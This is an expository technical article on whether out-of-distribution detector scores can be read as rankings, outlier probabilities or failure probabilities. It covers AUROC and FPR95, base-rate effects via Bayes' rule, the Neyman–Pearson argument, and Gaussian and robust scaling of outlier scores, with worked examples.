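# Calibration of out-of-distribution detector scores: ranking, outlier probability and failure probability

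## What a detector score is and what calibration would add

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object can only assign a photograph of an eleventh kind to one of those ten classes, and it often does so with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the model and gives each input a detector score, a number meant to be higher the more the input differs from the training data. Engineers use the score to decide when to withhold a prediction or send the input to a person.

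An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, for example because it belongs to a new class or was recorded with a changed sensor. Which inputs count as OOD depends on the application. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a graph that belongs to a known class but comes from a new domain. A detector of new classes should accept this graph, while a detector of new domains should flag it. The image benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" setting that counts pictures of known classes under changed conditions as ID, so a detector should flag only new classes.

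Researchers mostly grade out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors by how well their scores rank inputs. People who deploy a detector often also want to read its score as the probability that an input is OOD, or the probability that the model is wrong about it. Calibration would justify reading the score this way. A detector that outputs OOD probabilities is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives 0.7, about 70% are OOD.

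### Scores and thresholds

Many detectors compute their score from a classifier that already exists. The classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. Three common scores, written here so that a higher value always means "more likely OOD", are:

- Maximum softmax probability: −max p(c | x), the largest class probability with its sign reversed, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline.
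- Energy: −log Σ exp(f_c(x)), where f_c(x) is the logit of class c and the sum runs over the classes, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.
- Mahalanobis distance: the smallest value over the classes of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c), where h(x) is the network's internal description of the input, μ_c the average description of class c and Σ the covariance that the classes share, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

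None of these numbers has a usable unit. Liu and colleagues compare the energies of two images under a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A photograph from CIFAR-10 has energy −11.19, and a picture of a house number from another dataset has energy −7.11. The foreign image scores higher, as it should, but we can't tell from −7.11 alone how probable it is that the image is foreign. Liu and colleagues call the score "non-probabilistic".

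The softmax value is easier to misread as a calibrated probability, because it lies between 0 and 1 and is called a probability. For the same two images it is 1.0 and 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top-class probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher values, so the score still separated digits from noise quite well.

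To turn a score into a decision, an engineer picks a threshold τ, and the detector flags every input whose score exceeds it. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs flagged. Raising τ never increases either rate. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold from ID data alone, so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass. This is convenient because the model's builder already has ID data, but the detection rate stays unknown until OOD inputs turn up.

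### How researchers grade an ordering

A grade that depended on one threshold would reward a lucky choice, so most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as τ sweeps over all values. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the equivalent definition that is easier to think with:

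AUROC = P(s_OOD > s_ID) + ½ P(s_OOD = s_ID)

Here s_OOD is the score of a random OOD input and s_ID is the score of a random ID input. Suppose three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Changing the 5 to 500 doesn't change the AUROC.

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Squaring a positive score, taking its logarithm or rescaling it to lie between 0.49 and 0.51 therefore leaves every AUROC unchanged.

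The other common metric is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Liu and colleagues use this definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) instead defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two values can differ a good deal for the same detector, so readers comparing papers have to check which one each paper reports.

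FPR95 can differ substantially between detectors with similar AUROC. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, replacing the softmax score with the energy score raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, but reduced FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues show that FPR95, like AUROC, is the same for any two scores that rank inputs identically, so neither metric can show whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of anything.

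### Four readings of one number

Suppose a detector returns 0.95 for an input. A user could mean at least four things by it.

On the most modest reading, a detector score ranks inputs by how strange they look. That is enough for a person who will inspect only the hundred strangest inputs each day. AUROC measures how reliable the ranking is.

A second reading is rarity among ID inputs. The raw score does not supply it. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) makes the point with a rule such as "flag s > 15": as long as nobody knows how the scores of ordinary events spread out, the rule has an unknown false-alarm rate. The remedy is to compare the new score with the scores of ID inputs that the detector did not learn from. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, compute a conformal p-value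 in this way:

p = (number of held-out ID scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of held-out ID scores + 1)

If nine of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 10/1000, or 0.01. A detector that flags inputs with p of at most 0.01 will flag on average at most 1% of ID inputs, provided that new and held-out ID inputs are statistically interchangeable.

The p-value does not imply "a 99% chance that the input is OOD", because its formula describes only how ID inputs behave. An ID input can be rare. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a collection of cats, where a dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unusual draw from the right one. A good measure of rarity should flag the LaPerm even though it is ID. The review goes on to treat the two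 cases alike because the same methods detect them. An OOD input can also score as less unusual than ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models which learn the probability density of CIFAR-10 images may assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images themselves.

The third reading is the outlier probability, a number from 0 to 1 meant to give the chance that the input is OOD. *Evaluating outlier probabilities* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the outlier score, which can be any real number, and describes how a detector maps the input to a score, which a transformation then maps to a probability. The transformation can be as crude as rescaling the scores linearly to the interval from 0 to 1, which does not ensure that the result matches the chance that the input is OOD.

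Finally, a user may read the score as the failure probability, the chance that the monitored model's output for this input is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems when they set a baseline for both. Their CIFAR-10 classifier got about 5% of its test images wrong, and all of those images were ID. A model can also be right about an OOD input, such as one from a changed camera or a new hospital.

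The same raw score can mix the two. Bitterwolf and colleagues analyse a classifier with an extra class for foreign inputs and show that, with ideal training, its largest ordinary class probability is a product:

P(ID | x) × max P(class | x, ID)

A value of 0.5 can therefore belong to an input that has a 50% chance of being an outlier but would otherwise clearly be a cat, or to an in-distribution input that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A user who wants outlier probabilities should treat these inputs differently, but the distinction may not matter to someone concerned about wrong labels.

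In theory, no single score can be ideal both for separating OOD from ID inputs and for warning of errors. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible score for separating the two groups is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. That ratio doesn't take into account the model's predictions or how serious its errors are. In experiments on materials science data in *MOOD* (2026), the detectors on average separated ID from OOD inputs barely better than chance. Yet for every detector reported, in the median setting, holding back the predictions with the highest scores reduced the error more than holding back random ones did. The weakest detector, a plain feature norm, did so in 69% of settings.

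### Ranking and calibration are independent

A detector can have a perfect AUROC and still give poorly calibrated outlier probabilities. Röchner and colleagues mention a transformation that sends every outlier to 0.51 and every inlier to 0.49. The AUROC is 1 because every outlier scores above every inlier. But calibration would require 51% of the inputs scored 0.51 to be outliers, and all of them are. It would require 49% of the inputs scored 0.49 to be outliers, and none are. Each stated probability is therefore off by 49 percentage points.

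Suppose 10% of the inputs are outliers and the detector returns 0.1 for every input. The detector is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the inputs marked 0.1 are outliers. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between an outlier and an inlier is a tie, which counts as one half. Röchner and colleagues remark that such probabilities "are rarely helpful". They therefore ask for more than calibration, in particular for refinement, which means that inputs with similar probabilities should as far as possible be all outliers or all inliers.

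These are extreme cases, but calibration and ranking can also change independently in real detectors. *phepy* (2025) tests a detector that combines an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, with the Mahalanobis distance. The test sorts inputs into ten bins by the detector's confidence that they are ID, then compares the confidence in each bin with the share of inputs that are actually ID. The detector was clearly underconfident at first. After weighted artificial OOD inputs were added to its training, its confidence matched the actual share almost exactly. Its AUROC fell slightly, so a benchmark table that reported only AUROC would have shown the new training as a small loss in performance.

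Researchers disagree about how to measure the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies with a single number. Some papers also use "calibration" to mean improving the ranking of scores, which is different from making events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues list "calibration techniques" that add a small perturbation to the input and combine several layers of the network, both to push ID and OOD scores further apart. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) adds a correction to each score and requires only that the correction be larger, on average, for anomalies than for normal inputs.

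### From likelihood ratio to probability

What would it take to compute the chance that an input with score s is OOD? Write π for the base rate, the share of OOD inputs among all the inputs that the detector meets. Write p(s | OOD) and p(s | ID) for how often the score s occurs in each group. Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD | s) = π p(s | OOD) / [π p(s | OOD) + (1 − π) p(s | ID)]

Bitterwolf and colleagues use the same rule, stated for the probability that an input is ID and with the input itself in place of its score. Dividing the probability of OOD by the probability of ID makes the structure plainer:

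P(OOD | s) / P(ID | s) = [π / (1 − π)] × L(s), with L(s) = p(s | OOD) / p(s | ID)

The left side is the odds that the input is OOD given its score. The right side is the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio depends on the detector and the two kinds of input, and it is defined only if there is a single, definite OOD distribution. The base rate, which sets the prior odds, depends on where the detector is used.

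For any fixed base rate, the probability that an input is foreign rises with the likelihood ratio L(s). Both therefore rank inputs in the same order, whether foreign inputs are common or rare, as Bitterwolf and colleagues prove in a lemma. This means the base rate is needed to compute the probability but not to rank inputs.

Take a detector that flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. For the event "the detector flags the input", the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. At a base rate of 50% the prior odds are 1 to 1, the odds after an alarm are 18 to 1, and the probability is 18/19. At 1% the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the probability falls to 18/(18 + 99). In counts per 100,000 inputs:

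| Base rate | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Chance that a flagged input is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares a random OOD input with a random ID input, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If the alarm itself is used as a two-valued score, the AUROC is 0.925 in every row. An operator who takes an alarm to mean "probably foreign" is right in the first row, but nearly every alarm in the last row is false.

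The same arithmetic applies to related detection problems. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied a detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were true, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, 57% of alerts would be correct for one detector and 13% for the other, an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is more than nine times as high.

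Test sets seldom have mixes like those in the lower rows of the table. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in all their experiments. At that mix, 78% of the alarms in the worked example would be correct. Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly OOD. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that this area changes with the share of positives, here the OOD inputs, while AUROC does not. But researchers choose that share for their test set, so the area must be corrected before it applies to another mix.

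The figures in the table are also averages over all inputs that score above the threshold. At a base rate of 1%, an input that raises an alarm has, on average, a 15.4% chance of being OOD. But an input just above the threshold might have a likelihood ratio of 2, and hence a probability of 2%, while one far above it might have a ratio of 500 and a probability of 83%. The alarm doesn't distinguish these inputs, but a calibrated outlier probability that kept the detector's ordering would. Computing that probability requires the base rate and an estimate of the likelihood ratio at each score.

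## The case for treating scores only as a ranking

Ranking inputs takes no base rate, and most researchers ask no more of a detector than a good ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave an early argument for this when they proposed standard tasks and metrics for the field. They found that the softmax probability of the predicted class has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence". But they also found that it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, so its order can separate the two groups even where its value misleads. Some of their results:

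| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | Average top-class probability on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in blogs | 93% | 61% |

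The digit classifier gave foreign characters an average top-class probability of 86%, which is useless as a measure of confidence. Yet a randomly chosen digit got a higher value than a randomly chosen foreign character 96% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Adding 2 to one logit multiplies the odds of that class by about seven.

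Scores can also rank examples poorly. For blog text, the ranking was not much better than chance, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that these examples are unusually close to the training data. Ranking quality should therefore be measured on each task.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" rejects accuracy as the measure of a detector. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts every input as in-distribution is 99% accurate. The paper uses AUROC because it needs no threshold, but warns that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other, so it also reports the area under the precision-recall curve.

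### Why rescaling a score changes nothing

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score s with φ(s), where φ is a strictly increasing function, does not change the AUROC.

FPR95 uses a threshold computed from the scores themselves. If τ accepts 95% of ID inputs, then φ(τ) accepts the same ID inputs after φ is applied to the scores, and the detector flags the same OOD inputs as before. The same is true for every other percentage, so the whole ROC curve is unchanged, as Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis point out in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*.

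Benchmark designers have good reason to treat scores only as a ranking. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compares detectors whose scores include a sum of variances across five networks, a cosine distance to a nearby training example and a Mahalanobis distance. These scores have no common unit, so a benchmark that depended on their values would first have to invent one. AUROC depends only on how each score ranks inputs, so it can compare the detectors directly. On average over three OOD datasets, the nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 0.897 and the plain Mahalanobis distance 0.679. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) also judges a score by how it ranks inputs. A designer who uses AUROC also does not have to guess how often OOD inputs will occur in deployment.

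The invariance holds only if φ is the same function for every input. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, does not meet this condition. It divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, which preserves the order of the classes for each input but can change the order of the inputs by top probability. For example, if two inputs have class probabilities (0.64, 0.36, almost 0) and (0.66, 0.17, 0.17), a temperature of 2 changes their top probabilities to 0.57 and 0.50, which reverses their order. Ray writes that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, but the average AUROC in the same paper rises slightly, from 0.8665 to 0.8681.

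Some detectors deliberately change the ranking by rescaling each input's score differently. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each input's energy score by a factor computed from the network's activations for that input, which cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 35.5% to 16.6%. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant would have left the ranking, and therefore FPR95, unchanged.

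Accidentally breaking this condition, by scoring in-distribution and OOD inputs differently, can make a detector look far better than it is. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The detector score, called vacuity, is K/S, where K is the number of answer options and S is the total strength of the model's belief in them. Adding an empty fifth option to every question left AUROC at 0.581, as the theory predicts. Adding it only to the OOD questions raised AUROC to 0.851, although the model's evidence for the real options was the same. Published code had made this mistake by scoring four-option questions as if they had five, and the setting had spread to several projects.

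Combining detectors also requires more than their rankings. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) adds a new signal to the scores of 18 existing detectors, which it describes as being on "unrelated scales". Each score is first normalized by subtracting its average over ID inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. This doesn't change the AUROC of any individual score, but it affects the AUROC of the sum because it determines how much each score contributes.

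### Why the best detector need not output a probability

The theoretical argument for ranking comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests. Suppose that inputs come in four kinds, and that we know how common each kind is in the two groups:

| Kind of input | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| B | 4% | 40% | 10 |
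| C | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| D | 80% | 5% | 0.06 |

An engineer who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 5% should flag kinds A and B, which catches 80% of OOD inputs. Flagging a third of kind C would produce the same false-alarm rate but catch only 5% of OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate gained per unit of false-alarm rate, so the best plan is to flag inputs in descending order of ratio until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit.

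The general proof uses the same idea. Let F be the set of inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff c, and let G be any other set with the same false-alarm rate. The inputs in F but not in G make up the same share of ID inputs as those in G but not in F. The first group's ratios are all above c and the second group's are at most c, so replacing the first group with the second cannot raise the detection rate.

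The likelihood ratio is optimal at every false-alarm rate, so no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point. Paplhám and colleagues add that if the engineer instead assigns a penalty to each kind of error, the likelihood ratio remains optimal and only the cutoff changes.

Any strictly increasing function of the likelihood ratio gives the same ROC curve, as *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) also notes. In the example, the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 for kinds A to D give the same curve as the true ratios, or as the true probabilities at any base rate.

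Energy detectors provide a less artificial example. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a network so that its energy is low on ID inputs and high on a training set of OOD inputs, with a margin m_in for the first group and m_out for the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the energy that ideal training would produce. Rewritten in terms of the probability of being OOD, it is

E(x) = m_in + (m_out − m_in) × P(OOD | x)

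Energy ranks inputs as well as the probability of being OOD does, even though its values are not probabilities. With margins of −20 and −5, for example, an input with a 50% chance of being OOD gets an energy of −12.5.

A detector can also reach the best ranking with badly wrong probability estimates. Clémençon and colleagues show that a score falls short of the best AUROC only through the pairs of inputs it puts in the wrong order, and that each such pair lowers AUROC in proportion to the difference between the two true probabilities. Ranking an input with a 30% chance of being OOD above one with a 31% chance therefore lowers AUROC very little, and a detector that overstates every probability by half still reaches the best AUROC if it keeps the inputs in the right order.

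The lemma assumes a specific OOD distribution, and the best ranking against one distribution may be poor against another. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a detector which ranks inputs by their probability density under the ID distribution is equivalent to the ideal detector of uniform random noise. They see this as one reason density alone works badly on photographs of new classes. This dependence on the OOD distribution weakens the lemma's guarantee for any detector trained without the OOD inputs it will later receive. But it doesn't favor probabilities over rankings, since a probability would require the same missing distribution.

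### Thresholds and review quotas

Scores that only rank inputs can still be used to make decisions. The usual method, described by both Hassan and colleagues and *AOE* (2026), is to choose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With 1,000 held-out ID inputs, the engineer sorts their scores and uses the 950th lowest as the threshold. The detector then flags about 5% of new ID inputs, provided that they resemble the held-out ones. Conformal methods turn this approximate rate into a guarantee. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require OOD data, a base rate or probabilities.

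Some workplaces don't even need a threshold. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and a reviewer has time to inspect 100, the reviewer should take the 100 with the highest scores, whether the hundredth score is 0.9 or 0.02. Clémençon and Vayatis prove in *Ranking the Best Instances* that, when a fixed share of inputs is selected, choosing those with the highest probability of belonging to the sought group gives both the highest possible detection rate and the lowest possible false-alarm rate. The reviewer should inspect the same 100 inputs whatever the base rate is, although it affects how many of them are OOD.

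This is the strongest practical case for ranking, but it supports ranking in general better than it supports AUROC. Clémençon and Vayatis object that AUROC weights mistakes equally everywhere in the list, whereas the reviewer sees only the top. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 inputs are OOD. One detector puts 60 of them above every ID input and scatters the other 40 at random. Another puts all 100 just below the highest-scoring fifth of the ID inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. The reviewer finds about 60 OOD inputs with the first detector but none with the second, which ranks 1,980 ID inputs above all the OOD ones. Clémençon and Vayatis therefore propose a local version of AUROC, which also depends only on the order of the scores but counts a correctly ordered pair only if its positive member is in the top share.

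### What recent papers measure

Ranking metrics are still the norm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, lists AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and FPR95 as the common measures in the vast majority of visual tasks. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) describes AUROC as the standard metric on OpenOOD's online leaderboard and cites its independence from any particular decision boundary as an advantage. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses AUROC as its primary metric and also reports FPR95.

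Researchers outside computer vision have adopted the same measures. *OOD-RL-Bench* applies them to systems that learn by trial and error. *What Information Matters?* (2026) applies them to graphs and warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) uses them for a classifier of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. It also reports "detection error", the lowest possible average of the false-alarm rate and the share of OOD inputs missed. Detection error also depends only on the ranking, but it equals the chance of a wrong decision only if half of all inputs are OOD.

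Papers that do report calibration usually report it for class predictions. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) evaluates detection with AUROC and FPR95, and evaluates the calibration of class predictions with expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error does not measure how likely an input is to be OOD.

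Ray comes closer, with a "calibration head" that turns three signals into a number between 0 and 1. It is trained on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, with targets of 0.05 for ID and 0.95 for OOD. The ideal output is therefore 0.05 + 0.9 × P(OOD | x), where the probability assumes a base rate of 50%. This output increases with the probability, so it ranks inputs in the same order, but an input that is certain to be OOD gets 0.95 instead of 1. Ray evaluates the output by how well it separates ID from OOD inputs, and uses calibration error only for class predictions.

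*phepy* is an exception because it reports the calibration of the OOD score itself, both as a plot and as a single error value. Its underconfident detector already had an AUROC of 1 before the retraining. However, the test was easy. Only two of the seven datasets had labels that were certain, and the OOD one consisted of artificial random data without the dependencies between the real measurements.

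## The case for converting scores into outlier probabilities

A ranking puts the strangest inputs first, but it doesn't show where the outliers end. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, argue that a detector should instead return a number from 0 to 1 that users can read as the probability of being an outlier. Their setting differs slightly from that of most OOD papers because the detector scores every point in a single unlabelled dataset that already contains some outliers. The outliers correspond to OOD inputs and the inliers to ID inputs.

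### Why raw scores are hard to interpret

Different detectors use different scales, and a single detector's scale can shift between datasets, so a score that marks a clear outlier for one detector or dataset may be ordinary for another. Kriegel and colleagues add that even within one dataset, two points with the same score can be outliers to very different degrees. For example, if a detector scores each point by the distance to its nearest neighbour, a score of 1 is unusual in a cluster where neighbours are typically 0.1 apart but normal in one where they are typically 1 apart.

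To compare scales, Kriegel and colleagues ran several detectors on one synthetic dataset, a large normally distributed cluster of inliers with a few outliers spread evenly over a wider area. Five of the detectors gave these results:

| Detector | What the score measures | Scale | Gap between inlier and outlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | How low the fitted normal density is at the point | 0 to 1 | Clear, between 0.9 and 1 |
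| DB-Outlier | Share of points farther away than a set distance | 0 to 1 | Much smaller |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the k-th nearest point | 0 upwards, without limit | None |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How sparse the point's surroundings are compared with its neighbours' | About 1 for inliers, higher for outliers | None |
| ABOD | How much the angles to pairs of other points vary | 0 for outliers, up to more than 80,000 | None |

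The Gaussian model had an advantage here because the inliers were Gaussian. ABOD produced a usable ranking, with lower scores for more outlying points, but its scores provided no cutoff for marking a point as an outlier.

Kriegel and colleagues suggest that researchers paid little attention to this because they usually tested detectors by asking for the "top-n outliers". That list can match the true outliers exactly only if n equals the number of outliers, which users seldom know. A cancer registry that wants to find all its implausible records needs that number, whereas a reviewer with time for 100 inputs a day can set n to 100.

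Gao and Tan (2006) had already noted, in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*, that probabilities also let users derive a threshold from how bad each type of error is. If missing an outlier is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the user should flag every input whose outlier probability exceeds 10%. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2020) add that scores that are hard to interpret can quickly erode users' trust in a detector's predictions.

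### Linear and Gaussian scaling

The simplest conversion is linear scaling, which maps the lowest score in the dataset to 0 and the highest to 1:

(s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Min-max scaling converts a score of 2.0 to 0.64 if the scores run from 0.2 to 3.0, but to 0.06 if one extreme point with a score of 30 is added. Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023), in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers*, conclude that such scaling has no useful probabilistic interpretation.

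Kriegel and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a score is among all the scores in the dataset. They first adjust the scores, where necessary, so that inliers are near 0 and outliers are well above it. For LOF, this means subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with 0. For ABOD, it means taking −log(s / s_max), which also reverses the direction. Gaussian scaling then computes the mean and standard deviation (sd) of the scores and converts each score s to

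max(0, erf((s − mean) / (sd × √2)))

The formula uses the error function, erf, to convert a score z standard deviations above the mean into the probability that a normally distributed value lies within z standard deviations of its mean. With a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 1.5 becomes 0.683 and a score of 2.0 becomes 0.954. Every score at or below the mean becomes 0. Kriegel and colleagues also offer a version based on the gamma distribution, which fits nearest-neighbour and LOF scores on low-dimensional data better.

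Gaussian scaling never reverses the order of two points, but it gives the same value to all points that score below the mean. Kriegel and colleagues accept this loss because they consider the ranking of inliers uninteresting. Scores more than about nine standard deviations above the mean can also tie, because a computer working at ordinary precision rounds their scaled values to exactly 1. A reviewer who wants the 100 strangest inputs should therefore keep the raw scores too.

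Kriegel and colleagues measured the error of each conversion as the equally weighted average of the mean outlier probability given to inliers and the mean inlier probability given to outliers. For LOF on artificial normal clusters with background noise, the error was 21.6% with linear scaling and 2.3% with Gaussian scaling. On a dataset of handwritten digits with a few 4s as outliers, the error was 33.8% with linear scaling and 13.3% with Gaussian scaling. But for one detector on the same digits, Gaussian scaling raised the error from 53.7% to 58.0%. An error above 50% means that outliers received lower probabilities than inliers on average, and no conversion that preserves the ranking can be expected to correct this.

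This error falls as outlier probabilities move towards 1 and inlier probabilities towards 0, so a conversion can achieve a low error by assigning probabilities near 0 or 1 where the true chance is moderate. This fits the goal of Kriegel and colleagues, which they write is "not perfect calibration" but a clearer contrast between outliers and inliers.

### Why a Gaussian-scaled score is not yet a probability

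Gaussian scaling can give high outlier probabilities to points in a dataset that contains no outliers. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, about 2.3% of the points score 2.0 or more, and each of these gets an outlier probability of at least 0.954, although the correct probability is 0. A quarter of all points get a probability above 0.5, and the average is 0.25. The distribution of these probabilities would be the same for any other mean and standard deviation, because the formula standardises the scores first.

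For normally distributed scores above the mean, the formula gives 1 − 2q, where q is the share of points with an equal or higher score. The value 0.954 therefore means that the score is rare, with 2.3% of points scoring at least this high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point is an outlier also depends on the base rate of outliers and on how often outliers get this score, and the formula includes neither.

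Suppose an engineer fits Gaussian scaling to these inlier scores and applies it to data whose outlier scores are also normally distributed, with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Gaussian scaling converts a score of 2.0 to 0.954, regardless of how common outliers are. But the probability that an input with this score is an outlier does depend on how common they are. A score of 2.0 is about 4.5 times as likely for an outlier as for an inlier, so the probability is 4% if 1% of inputs are outliers and 33% if 10% are.

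Fitting the formula to a mixture of inliers and outliers doesn't solve this. Additional high-scoring outliers usually raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers the converted value of every score that stays above the mean. But under Bayes' rule, a higher base rate of outliers should raise the outlier probability.

Some label-free conversions explicitly express how rare a score is. In *Merlion*, a software library for time series, Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2021) convert the scores of different detectors to z-scores, so that their sizes are distributed like those of standard normal values. They call this "calibration", but it does not estimate the share of outliers. Muhr and colleagues compare a point's distance score with a set of distances between reference points, and a result of 99% means that the distance is in the top 1% of that set. When they used all the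 distances in a dataset, even outliers often got low values, because distances to near neighbours are short compared with distances between arbitrary points. Using only distances to nearby reference points increased the contrast. The percentage therefore depends on the comparison set as well as the point.

### Robust scaling

*Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) addresses the effect of outliers on the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Outliers give the scores a long upper tail. This raises the mean, so more outliers fall below it and get a probability of 0. It also raises the standard deviation, so probabilities increase too slowly above the mean.

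Robust Gaussian scaling uses the same formula with estimates that extreme scores barely affect. One version replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the normalized median absolute deviation (nMAD). The nMAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, multiplied by about 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

Take ten scores: 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 5.0, where the last two belong to outliers. The mean is 1.45 and the standard deviation 1.23, while the median is 1.0 and the nMAD 0.22. The highest inlier score and the two outlier scores become:

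| Score | Mean and standard deviation | Median and nMAD | Mean and nMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (inlier) | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2.0 (outlier) | 0.34 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 5.0 (outlier) | 0.996 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Gaussian scaling gives the outlier at 2.0 an outlier probability of only 0.34, because the score of 5.0 inflates the mean and standard deviation. Replacing them with the median and nMAD corrects this, but also gives an ordinary inlier a probability of 0.63.

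Röchner and colleagues tested the idea on 21 real datasets with 11 detectors, giving 231 sets of scores. They converted each set to probabilities in 12 ways, using linear scaling, ordinary Gaussian scaling and ten robust variants. Using the true labels, they evaluated the probabilities assigned to outliers and inliers separately. Their measures were the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome), sharpness (how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1), refinement and calibration.

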